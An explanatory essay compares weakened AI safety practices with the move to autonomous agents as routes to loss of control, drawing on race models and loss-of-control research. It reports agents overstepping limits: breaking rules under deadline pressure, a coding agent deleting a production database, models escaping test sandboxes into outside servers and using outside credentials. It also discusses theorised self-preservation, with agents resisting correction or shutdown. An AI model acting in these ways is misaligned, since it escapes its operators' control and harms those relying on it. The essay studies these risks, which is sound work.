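# Eroded AI safety practices and the shift to autonomous agents: comparing two routes to catastrophe

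## The two routes and the harms they can lead to

Competition to bring capable AI systems to market first pushes companies to do two things that worry safety researchers. They cut corners on testing, safeguards, security and transparency, a weakening of safety practices called safety erosion. They also build agents, AI systems that pursue goals over many steps with little human direction. An early survey of the field, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), covered both in its warning that a race can compel companies and governments to "deploy unsafe AIs or cede control".

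It is less clear whether the two routes deserve equal weight. Agents are central to most accounts of how people could lose control of AI. Safety erosion may be central to that risk too, or it may mainly help criminals and let ordinary faults go unnoticed. The answer affects which problem to fix first. A regulator with few inspectors could have them check that companies test and secure their models, whatever those models do, or focus on how much autonomy companies give them.

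Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI, or making a system pursue what people intend, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a user with bad intentions. They think better techniques could in principle avoid this tradeoff. But a government that worried only about misaligned agents could leave the public more exposed to malicious people.

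### The four-step argument

The standard case for taking loss of control seriously starts with developers racing to build systems more capable than people, and none of them can easily drop out. Both routes begin with this race, because competition rewards developers for releasing systems early and for building systems that can do a whole job unaided.

The next step concerns instrumental sub-goals, which are intermediate aims that help with almost any final goal. A machine sent to fetch coffee cannot do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives the usual examples, including self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, acquiring resources and self-improvement. According to that paper, developers cannot simply forbid these aims in training because nobody knows how to define them formally. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an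 Existential Risk?*, bases much of the case on the claim that agents with problematic objectives and far more than human intelligence would plausibly have an incentive to seek power over people. The shift to agents contributes most at this step, since a system without goals has no sub-goals. Safety erosion contributes less, though a shortened test may miss these tendencies.

As capability rises, people lose the ability to reliably inspect, correct and shut down the system. In the usual argument, capability alone causes this, because past some threshold the system can defeat every attempt to contain it. Safety erosion lowers that threshold, so a company that has stopped monitoring a system, or given it unrestricted access to internal servers, can lose oversight of it even if it is much weaker than the system the usual argument describes.

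In the last step, the system pursues its own goals, and what people want no longer determines the outcome. How much it achieves depends on what those goals are and what obstacles remain, so both routes affect this step too.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) supports a similar division. It names three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. Agency mostly affects the first two, and safety erosion mostly affects the third. The report also finds that experts disagree widely about the risk. Some of the sceptics it describes expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time, which assumes that companies keep the monitors running.

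The argument has less experimental support than its prominence suggests. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that loss of control might require, including self-preservation, strategic deception and autonomous replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support. Only two studies covered autonomous replication, and their results conflicted. No study did well on external validity, which is whether laboratory results carry over to real use. The judgment is based on systems from mid-2025 or earlier, more than a year older than the agents now in use.

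### Agents and the practices around them

A system that only answers questions returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent chooses and takes actions itself, using tools such as a web browser, a payment account or a command line. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) illustrates the difference with two financial advisers, one that can only recommend trades and one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars on its own. A client can still ignore bad advice from the first.

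Between these two lie many degrees. No definition of an agent has wide acceptance, as *The AI Agent Index* (2025) notes, and under the traditional one even a thermostat would qualify, which is one reason why *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) treats agency as a spectrum. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) identifies four characteristics that push a system along it:

- It can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
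- It affects the world without a person in between.
- It behaves as if it had a particular objective.
- It plans over a long horizon.

Few current AI products lack goal-directedness entirely. A model trained only to imitate human text is not goal-directed, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), but developers typically add some goal-directedness when they train it further on instructions and human feedback.

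Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy from A.0 to A.5. At A.0 the system acts only as its principal, the person or group it serves, dictates. At A.3 it does most tasks alone but needs input for critical decisions. At A.5 it works without any oversight or control. They consider this undesirable because the principal loses control, unless the system is aligned, contained and limited in what it can do. They add that the same model can be a weak or a strong agent depending on its tools and setting. A company can therefore move a product far up the scale without training a new model.

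Safety erosion, by contrast, can affect any system, agent or not. It has four channels, and a company that sells an AI assistant to accountants could go down all of them:

- **Shortened testing:** a rival announces a launch, and the company ships its update after two days of tests where it had planned two weeks.
- **Loosened safeguards:** safeguards are the measures that limit what a model will do or may do, such as trained refusals, filters, monitors and permission limits. Customers complain that the assistant asks for approval before it pays each invoice, and the company removes the prompt.
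- **Weak security:** the company keeps the model's files on a server that every contractor can open.
- **Reduced transparency:** staff discover that the assistant sometimes invents invoice numbers, and the company leaves this out of its public documentation.

The two routes overlap at the invoice prompt. A playbook by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, distinguishes a system's affordances (the means it has of affecting the world) from its permissions (the authority to use them). By this distinction, connecting the assistant to a bank account is a step towards agency, and letting it pay without approval removes a safeguard. The line is partly a convention, since removing the prompt also makes the assistant more autonomous. A company can take both steps in one update, which makes it hard to divide the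 blame for a bad payment between them.

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Safety erosion has no specific harm of its own. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies race pressure and corporate indifference as "risk amplifiers", which make every kind of AI risk more likely and more severe. The harms they could amplify fall into three groups.

Misuse is harm that a person causes deliberately with the help of AI. For example, a blackmailer might have a model write threats and fake photographs. An accident is harm that nobody intended and that people can still stop and correct. For example, an AI tax assistant might apply last year's rules and get several hundred returns wrong, which the firm then amends. Loss of control means that AI systems act in ways their operators did not authorise and that people cannot readily stop or correct them. Stix and colleagues discuss a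 scenario in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports slow drastically, and the system resists removal when people take the machines offline.

These categories overlap. Bengio and colleagues point out that somebody could instruct a system to undermine human control, and misuse would then lead to loss of control. Misalignment, where a system pursues something other than what its developers or operators intended, can cause loss of control but doesn't always do so. Uuk and colleagues observe that sufficient safety measures might keep even an unaligned system under control. If so, a company that removes those measures can lose control of a misaligned system that they had kept in check. If Stix and colleagues are right that malfunctions alone could also trigger a loss of control, misalignment isn't necessary either.

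Safety erosion matters most obviously for accidents. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes severe harm from AI mistakes as significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because standard safety engineering, such as testing, works well where there is no adversary. That lower likelihood depends on companies continuing to do the testing.

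### How much control, and for how long

Definitions of loss of control differ on how much must go wrong before the term applies. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date".

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda that scientists from companies, universities and governments jointly wrote, defines loss of control as advanced AI systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The definition applies whether people passively cede control or the systems actively undermine it. The 2025 edition gave artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people, as its example of an advanced system. The 2026 edition keeps the definition but drops the example, which leaves more room to include less capable systems.

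Apollo's playbook uses two scales instead: severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control in them, and could estimate an economic cost for 12. They then distinguished three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes limited harm and is easy to contain. Their example is a coding system that wiped a production database after instructions not to change anything. The upper limit is a loss of about $1.4 billion, which they took from a US government threshold for national-level events and adjusted for inflation.
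- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction.

Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. Since none fell below the threshold, Stix and colleagues conclude that deviation is not true loss of control.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because people who write about catastrophe choose catastrophic scenarios. Even the least expensive of the 12 would cost around $30 billion, about twenty times the threshold. Stix and colleagues also used the same cost estimate for both scales, so their chart cannot distinguish severe harm from lasting harm. They acknowledge that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse. It makes more sense to treat deviation as the lowest degree of loss of control than to leave it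 out.

The Singapore definition and Apollo's can also give opposite results. Suppose an agent destroys a bank's records at a cost of $5 billion and staff switch it off within the hour. The event is far above Apollo's threshold for deviation, but it fails the Singapore test because staff regained control quickly. A program that copies itself from server to server and defeats every attempt to remove it, but does little damage, would meet the Singapore test and fall below Apollo's threshold. Bengio and colleagues require that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its taxonomy of responses on the distinction between these two cases, which corresponds roughly to Apollo's line between bounded and strict.

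*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses a much wider definition, in which control is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose this ability through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control and with systems far below superintelligence. The wider the definition of loss of control, the less it depends on powerful agents and the more it can include harms from safety erosion.

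The same pattern holds across Apollo's degrees of loss of control. A deviation like the database deletion requires some agency, because a system that only answers questions cannot delete anything. Once the system can act, whether the slip does harm depends largely on safeguards such as permission limits or backups. For bounded loss of control, the harm has to outlast serious attempts to contain it, which probably requires both a system that keeps going and defences that fail in several places. The case for putting agents first is strongest for strict loss of control. Uuk and colleagues concentrate on power-seeking systems because it is much harder to recover from a system that actively resists correction than from one that is only unpredictable, and on the four-step argument ordinary safeguards would fail against such a system. Even so, a crisis can grow from one degree into the next, and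 good safeguards might stop it while it is still bounded.

### What "matters as much" could mean

People who agree on a degree can still disagree about the comparison, because "matters as much" has three readings. The first is the size of each effect alone, meaning how much risk safety erosion would add if AI systems only answered questions, and how much agents would add if developers were careful. The second is the size of each effect given the other, meaning how much risk further cuts to testing or security add once companies already deploy agents, and how much agents add where practices are already poor. The third is how much risk remains after removing one of the two and leaving the other in place.

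How the two routes compare can depend heavily on whether each is considered alone or added to the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a bounded loss of control over some period is 1 in 1,000 with neither route present, 2 in 1,000 with safety erosion alone, 5 in 1,000 with agents alone, and 30 in 1,000 with both. Alone, agents add four times as much risk as safety erosion (4 in 1,000 against 1). When the other route is already present, they add nearly the same amount (28 in 1,000 for agents and 25 for erosion). With both present, restoring good practices would reduce the chance to 5 in 1,000 and withdrawing agents would reduce it to 2 in 1,000, so either remedy would eliminate most of the risk.

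Removing a route may not undo its effects. A company that lengthens its tests still cannot recall a model that thieves have copied, and customers who have handed their daily work to agents may not be willing to take it back.

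## How competition produces both routes

Competition can make firms cut corners even when all of them would rather not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms are about to launch rival AI products in a market worth $100 million. Each decides whether to finish its safety tests or skip them. If both make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one skips, it launches first and takes $80 million. Each firm that skips also runs a 10% chance of causing a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits. One firm's expected profits, in millions of dollars, are then:

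| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | 50 | 18 |
| Firm skips | 72 | 40.5 |

Skipping pays better whatever the rival does. Both firms therefore skip, and each expects $40.5 million instead of the $50 million it could have had if both had tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm can fix this collective-action problem alone, because a firm that tests while its rival skips is left with $18 million.

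The firms' incentives change when skipping is more dangerous. If skipping carries a 40% chance of disaster, a firm that skips alone expects $48 million, slightly less than it would get by testing alongside a careful rival. If its rival skips, it expects $18 million from skipping too and $12 million from testing. Each firm therefore does best by matching the other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same shift in a model where two firms decide when to stop developing a dangerous technology. The paper quotes Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who answered "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too.

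At 10%, an agreement to test needs penalties because each firm gains by breaking it. At 40%, neither firm would break it as long as it could see the other keeping it, but that is hard to see. In *Racing to Ruin*, racing until disaster strikes can become self-sustaining if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped.

Theorists disagree about whether a worse catastrophe would slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a catastrophe that hits every player, so its size cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. But in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed at every moment, and find that a high enough risk makes all-out racing unsustainable. The two-firm example suggests why the results differ. A firm faces the danger from its rival's skipped tests whether or not it runs its own, so only the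 danger from skipping its own tests affects its decision.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It argues that racing is not in a competitor's own interest, because the benefits of winning may be overestimated and racing makes opponents more likely to race.

### A model of cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how far safety falls when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Their model has five variables:

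- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is low, a team can gain a lot of ground by skimping on precautions.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

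Each team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, because the rival would have succeeded with probability s and the team values a rival's success e less than its own. The expected gain is therefore εse/µ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the extra danger arises only if the team wins. In equilibrium, where no team wants to change its choice, the gain equals the loss, so s = µ/(en), or total safety where that formula exceeds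 1.

With µ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. The gain from a small cut ε in safety is ε/µ per unit of stake, however many teams there are. But with more teams, each is less likely to be the one whose AI gets built, so it worries less about that AI being unsafe.

Extra teams reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With µ at 10 and e at 1, the formula gives a disaster risk of about 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

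Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. In the example with two teams and a 50% risk, the risk rises to 67% once each team learns its own capability. By contrast, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that firms have more trouble sustaining a slower pace when they can hide new capabilities. The two models are set up differently. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, so they can use the information only to judge how much risk they need to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, so secrecy lets one firm build a bigger lead before the other reacts.

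### More firms, less safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) replace the abstract safety level with a budget. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. According to a summary from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago, where two of the three authors work, the model assumes that firms believe being first is enormously valuable and that advanced systems could cause an existential catastrophe if companies build or deploy them unsafely.

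As more firms enter and divide a fixed total of industry resources, each spends a larger share on speed and a smaller share on safety. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In markets with few firms, extra resources can make development safer, because a firm can then fund both speed and precautions.

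Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, looks at speed alone. Each lab puts 5% of its computing power into safety research and chooses only how much to put into making its AI more capable. With two labs, each chooses 11%. With three, each chooses 50%, and with four, each chooses 95%, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe is 53%, 75% and 81% respectively, against 6% under a common rule that sets the same capability research share for every lab. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from an outside scenario and adjusted the model so that three labs would each put half their computing power into capability research.

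In one of Gan's variations, every lab has to put 25% of its computing power into safety, and three competing labs respond by moving all the rest into capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, a smaller drop than if they had kept their old pace. A rule that restores safety work can therefore lose part of its effect if it does not also address the race between labs.

The two models also differ on what one careful firm can achieve. In the Chicago model, if a firm credibly commits to a slower, safer approach, its competitors slow down too. In Gan's model, their response depends on the size of the prize for winning relative to what a losing lab keeps. With three labs and Gan's baseline numbers, the others don't change speed if one lab slows down a little, and they slow down only part of the way if it slows down a lot.

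None of these models lets a developer choose what kind of system to build. Armstrong's teams pick a level of precaution, the Chicago firms split a budget, and Gan's labs, whose payoff excludes customer revenue, set a research share. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose how fast to go or when to stop. Armstrong and colleagues note that their model also fits other technology races, and its equations would be the same if the teams were developing a drug.

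The models therefore explain why competitors hurry and skimp on safety, but they don't explain the turn to agents. Treating an agent as a less cautious design, with a lower s, would fit agents into the models only as another way to skimp on safety, and would leave out customers' demand for them. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) lists among the open questions for economists how competition shapes the types of agents that companies train and deploy.

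### Why buyers want systems that act

Advisory systems might give people most of the benefits of AI without the danger. Holden Karnofsky, an early proponent, pointed to Google Maps, which works out the best route but leaves the driving to the user. He thought that developers of advanced AI could separate working out what to do from doing it, as most software does.

The essayist Gwern replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that market pressure will lead companies to remove the person who approves each action. That person becomes the slowest part of the process, and the delay matters more as the system gets faster. If the system takes ten seconds to reach a decision and a reviewer takes another ten, removing the reviewer doubles the speed. If the system needs only one second, removing the reviewer makes the process eleven times as fast. The time saved can justify replacing the reviewer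 even with a system that is worse in other respects.

Gwern adds that the reviewer may stop being much of a check anyway. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as a team, the human partner at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick.

Buyers also pay for results. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive, and an investor who asks for a stock tip wants the profit. Grey and Segerie likewise distinguish between telling a system to send a particular email and asking it to raise customer satisfaction. They think economic incentives strongly favour systems that can do the second.

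Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to work on a problem. An agent can also decline to act, so in principle it can always match an adviser, provided it has learned when acting does not help. This argument is less well supported than the economic one, because language models get much of their ability from predicting existing text, which involves no action in the world. But buyers could prefer an agent even if it were no more intelligent than the adviser it replaced.

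Products released in 2026 fit the economic argument. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, can shop for their users. According to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026), the user reviews the merchant, the items and the total, then authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan before the dot pays. In July the company launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for office work that gathers information from a user's apps and files and turns it into finished documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Android Authority's headline, *OpenAI launches an AI agent built to automate your entire job* (2026), shows the appeal.

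Customers' use of a product is better evidence of demand than its launch, which only shows what the company expects to sell. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reported that staff at Nvidia, Virgin Atlantic and other companies had used ChatGPT Work during its test phase for jobs such as going through thousands of sales leads. Few firms would pay people to do each step of such a job by hand if an agent could do it.

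### A product and a saved cost

Competition encourages companies to build agents because many customers want them and will like a product less without them. It encourages safety erosion mostly because cutting safety work saves the developer time and money. A company that skips half its tests can offer the same product sooner or at a lower price, but customers don't ask for less testing and may leave if they find out about it. A regulator may also fine the company. Pressure from buyers can therefore discourage erosion, even though it encourages the shift to agents.

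This contrast is less clear for loosened safeguards, because customers can want those too, as the accountants who complained about the invoice prompt did. The approval step for dots similarly protects the buyer but slows the purchase. If Gwern is right about the cost of human review, companies will feel some pressure to drop such steps as their agents become more reliable.

### When competition rewards safety

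Customers can also push developers toward stronger safeguards, especially businesses that could lose money when an agent makes a mistake. OpenAI sells large companies a product called Presence, which lets them decide what an agent may do, when it needs approval and when a person should take over. Each agent gets only the information and system access that its job requires. ChatGPT Work has similar controls for companies that are nervous about giving agents access to their systems. The safeguards are part of what these customers pay for, so a rival with weaker ones could lose the sale.

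Liability can have a similar effect by making developers pay for some of the harm they cause. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release an AI product now or test it privately and release it later. Early release wins a larger market share, but it reveals whether the product is safe, and the firm is liable for part of any harm. If the chance that the product is unsafe is fairly low, the firms may rush into the market. At a higher chance, each may hold back in the hope that the other's release will show whether the product is safe, so competition delays release. When the chance is higher still, both wait, as they would if they were maximising their joint profits.

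Choi and colleagues also calculate how much liability would align a firm's incentives with society's. For a single firm, the ratio of the harm it does not pay for to the harm it does pay for must equal the ratio of consumers' benefit to its profit. If consumers gain $2 for every $1 of profit, the firm should pay for a third of the total harm. With two firms, this isn't sufficient because each still wants to be first. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing the advantage of moving first or, where that is impractical, regulating releases directly.

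Markets might even restrain the agents themselves. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms whose agents divert some computing capacity from useful work to an unauthorised task. In the model, competitive prices limit this diversion. But as agents across the economy divert more capacity, a loss that hits many firms at once becomes more likely, and no single investor takes into account their own contribution to that risk.

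Competition therefore guards better against ordinary accidents than against loss of control. A bank will notice within days if its agent pays the wrong people, and it can switch to another supplier. It has no easy way to tell whether the developer cut its tests for deception or left the model's files poorly protected. Liability also works less well against loss of control. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after the first period and prevent further harm. In a strict loss of control, nobody could withdraw the system, and there might be no court left to award damages.

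## What goal-directed agents add, and whether loss of control needs them

A loss of control lasts only if something keeps it going after people notice the problem and try to fix it. Carlsmith illustrates this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or evade cleanup. A capable agent with the wrong objective might try to do both. The case that agents matter more than careless safety practices rests mainly on this difference.

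Carlsmith also describes a misaligned system that would do harm without threatening humanity. An AI system running an electrical grid is meant to supply two towns, but because of a flaw in its objectives, it supplies only one during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system does not hack into other computers for more processing power or resist when engineers disconnect it. A company that skimped on testing would be more likely to install such a system, and one that skimped on monitoring would take longer to notice the blackout, though neither lapse would make the system resist repair.

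A power-seeking agent might resist correction, and if one method failed, it could try another. If it understood that engineers were about to change its objective, it would have a reason to stop them, because the change would leave the old objective unmet.

### Agents that work around rules

Experiments already show agents working around obstacles. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes tests in which agents could not complete their tasks without breaking a rule. In one, the rules banned flights, but only a flight could meet the user's deadline. The right response was to refuse and explain why. Jiang and Tang found that agents under this pressure broke safety rules to finish the task. Models with more advanced reasoning wrote out justifications for breaking the rules, and their compliance declined faster.

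Jiang and Tang also ran a milder test without such a conflict. They stretched travel-planning tasks to more than 50 steps, compared with the 10 to 20 typical of such benchmarks, or made the agents' tools occasionally return errors. The agents then broke more of the constraints, especially explicit ones such as a budget. This is weaker evidence, because an agent that overspends at step 50 may have lost track of the budget rather than decided to ignore it.

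Anthropic found something similar when it monitored its model Claude Mythos 5.1. Unwanted actions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, and they served the user's task rather than a separate goal. The monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. But an agent can get past a barrier and do damage without a separate goal. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how, in July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

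### Why an agent might resist correction

There is less evidence that agents would resist correction to pursue their own goals, so this part of the case relies more on the theory that systems that plan strategically will seek power as an instrumental sub-goal. Carlsmith illustrates this with an experiment where OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The players still learned to control boxes and ramps, and the hiders locked these in place so the seekers could not use them.

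One objection is that people plan strategically too, and most don't especially want power. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how easy power is to get. Most people would not devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but nearly everyone would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. On this view, safety practices matter more than they usually do in the agency-first case. For an agent, an unprotected server full of passwords is much like that cheque. Good security makes power harder to seize, so an agent with the same objective has less reason to try.

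Another objection is that training may remove power-seeking. Developers penalise it when they see it, so a system might learn never to consider plans for gaining power, even if its objectives had other flaws. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen. But the system would have to keep overlooking options that it fully understood and that would help it, which seems hard to achieve.

### Carlsmith's six premises

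Carlsmith turns these ideas into a six-premise argument that by 2070 AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable systems that make plans and understand how power would help them | 65% |
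| Developers have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
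| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022 and asks readers to treat all the numbers as rough. A long chain of premises can make the result too low, because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability. A catastrophe could also happen if one of the premises were false.

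The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than when Carlsmith wrote. "Highly capable" here means better than the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or hacking. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, completed a calculation about black holes that had been too laborious for physicists to finish. The incentives to build agents are also clear from the products companies already sell. Treating both premises as certain and leaving the other four unchanged gives 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%.

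Safety erosion affects the next three premises. Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to expose many power-seeking systems before release, unless they deceive the testers, so a company that cuts its tests will find more flawed systems attractive to deploy. Carlsmith has doubts about the fourth premise partly because smaller failures, or warning shots, would prompt people to act before the damage reached $1 trillion. People are less likely to act if companies keep their failures quiet. The fifth premise depends on whether people can still contain the damage once it is that large.

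As an invented example, suppose good practices everywhere reduced these three probabilities from 40%, 65% and 40% to 30%, 50% and 30%. The overall risk would fall from about 10% to about 4%. Better practices would eliminate more than half of the risk, even though the argument is entirely about agents.

Without agents, Carlsmith's first premise fails and the risk on this route falls to zero. Agency looks decisive only because he chose to examine power-seeking systems and excluded other ways that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. His argument therefore cannot show that the risk from those other routes is small.

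### Three ingredients and an AI without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, whose lead author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes a broader claim for agency. It divides agency into three ingredients, each of which comes in degrees:

- **Affordances** are a system's means of acting, as in Apollo's playbook. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, has none, however intelligent they are.
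- **Goal-directedness** is a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess program has it because it favours winning over losing.
- **Intelligence** covers knowledge and the ability to learn and reason.

The paper claims that only a system with intelligence, goals and the means to act poses the dangers it describes, so removing any one of the three would prevent most kinds of loss of control. A self-driving car can safely have goals and the means to act if its intelligence is narrow enough, and a very intelligent system could be safe if it had no goals.

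Scientist AI is a proposed system of the latter kind. It combines a world model, which generates theories that would explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to calculate the probability that an answer to a question is true. It has no lasting goals and can only give probabilities. Its forecasts could still influence events. For example, an election forecast could bring about the predicted result by swaying voters. To prevent this, users can ask the system to predict what would happen in a world where it does not exist.

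The design uses Bayesian statistics. Each theory gets a weight proportional to how well it fits the data multiplied by its prior probability, which halves with every extra bit of information needed to state the theory. Suppose an agent proposes to delete hospital files, and two theories fit the evidence equally well. The simpler theory is that the files are duplicates, and the other, which takes three more bits to state, is that they are the only copies of patients' records. The second theory is then 1/2³, or one eighth, as likely as the first, so its weight is 1/9. If deletion is harmless under the first theory and certainly harmful under the second, the chance of harm is about 11%.

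The paper proposes using Scientist AI this way as a guardrail for agents. If the operators had set a limit of 1%, the guardrail would block the deletion. A conventional neural network could fit the same evidence with the first theory alone, and would then predict no danger.

The paper argues that Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power, because its answers would come closer to the single correct probability. It says that current systems, by contrast, become more prone to deception when developers train them with more computing power. But the guarantee for Scientist AI holds only in the limit of infinite computing power, and researchers have so far tried the underlying methods only on short theories in specific fields. A guardrail must also be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so developers would have to build advanced non-agentic systems as fast as their rivals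 build agents.

Even this paper lists corner-cutting among the possible causes of an irreversible loss of control, alongside technical failures and malicious use, and says that the risk grows as developers become less cautious. But its central claim is that most of these disasters would not happen if the system lacked goals, however careless its developers were.

### How long a task agents can complete

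One of the three ingredients is growing quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The figure now doubles about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year.

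An agent that succeeds at a task half the time is a greater threat if it can keep trying. With only one attempt at each task, it would complete a plan that needed four such tasks in a row about 6% of the time. But if each attempt is independent, four attempts at one task give it a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether it gets those extra attempts depends partly on whether anyone notices the failures.

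Longer tasks also make supervision harder. An agent may take hundreds of steps to do a job that takes a person 27 hours, or more than three working days. A manager who checks only the finished work will not see those steps.

The gains are uneven, however, and have been largest in work that a computer can check automatically, such as coding and mathematics. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

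Breaking into a server is easy to check, because the attempt either works or fails. Holding on to power over a country for years requires much more judgement, and the feedback is slow and ambiguous. METR's figures are therefore better evidence that agents have the means for a deviation or a bounded loss of control than that they have the means for a strict one. The figures also measure only what agents can do, which may differ greatly from what they try to do.

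### Agents that behave differently

Anthropic's tests show how much agents can differ in what they try. The company put several Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to confine a program. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

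All three models can act as agents, and Mythos 5.2 is Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity work. Yet it left the sandbox only about one-thirteenth as often as Mythos 5, so greater agency and capability don't always bring more danger. The most likely explanation is a difference in training, so a developer's choices can matter a great deal even after it has decided to build an agent. A developer in a hurry might have released a model that behaved like Mythos 5.

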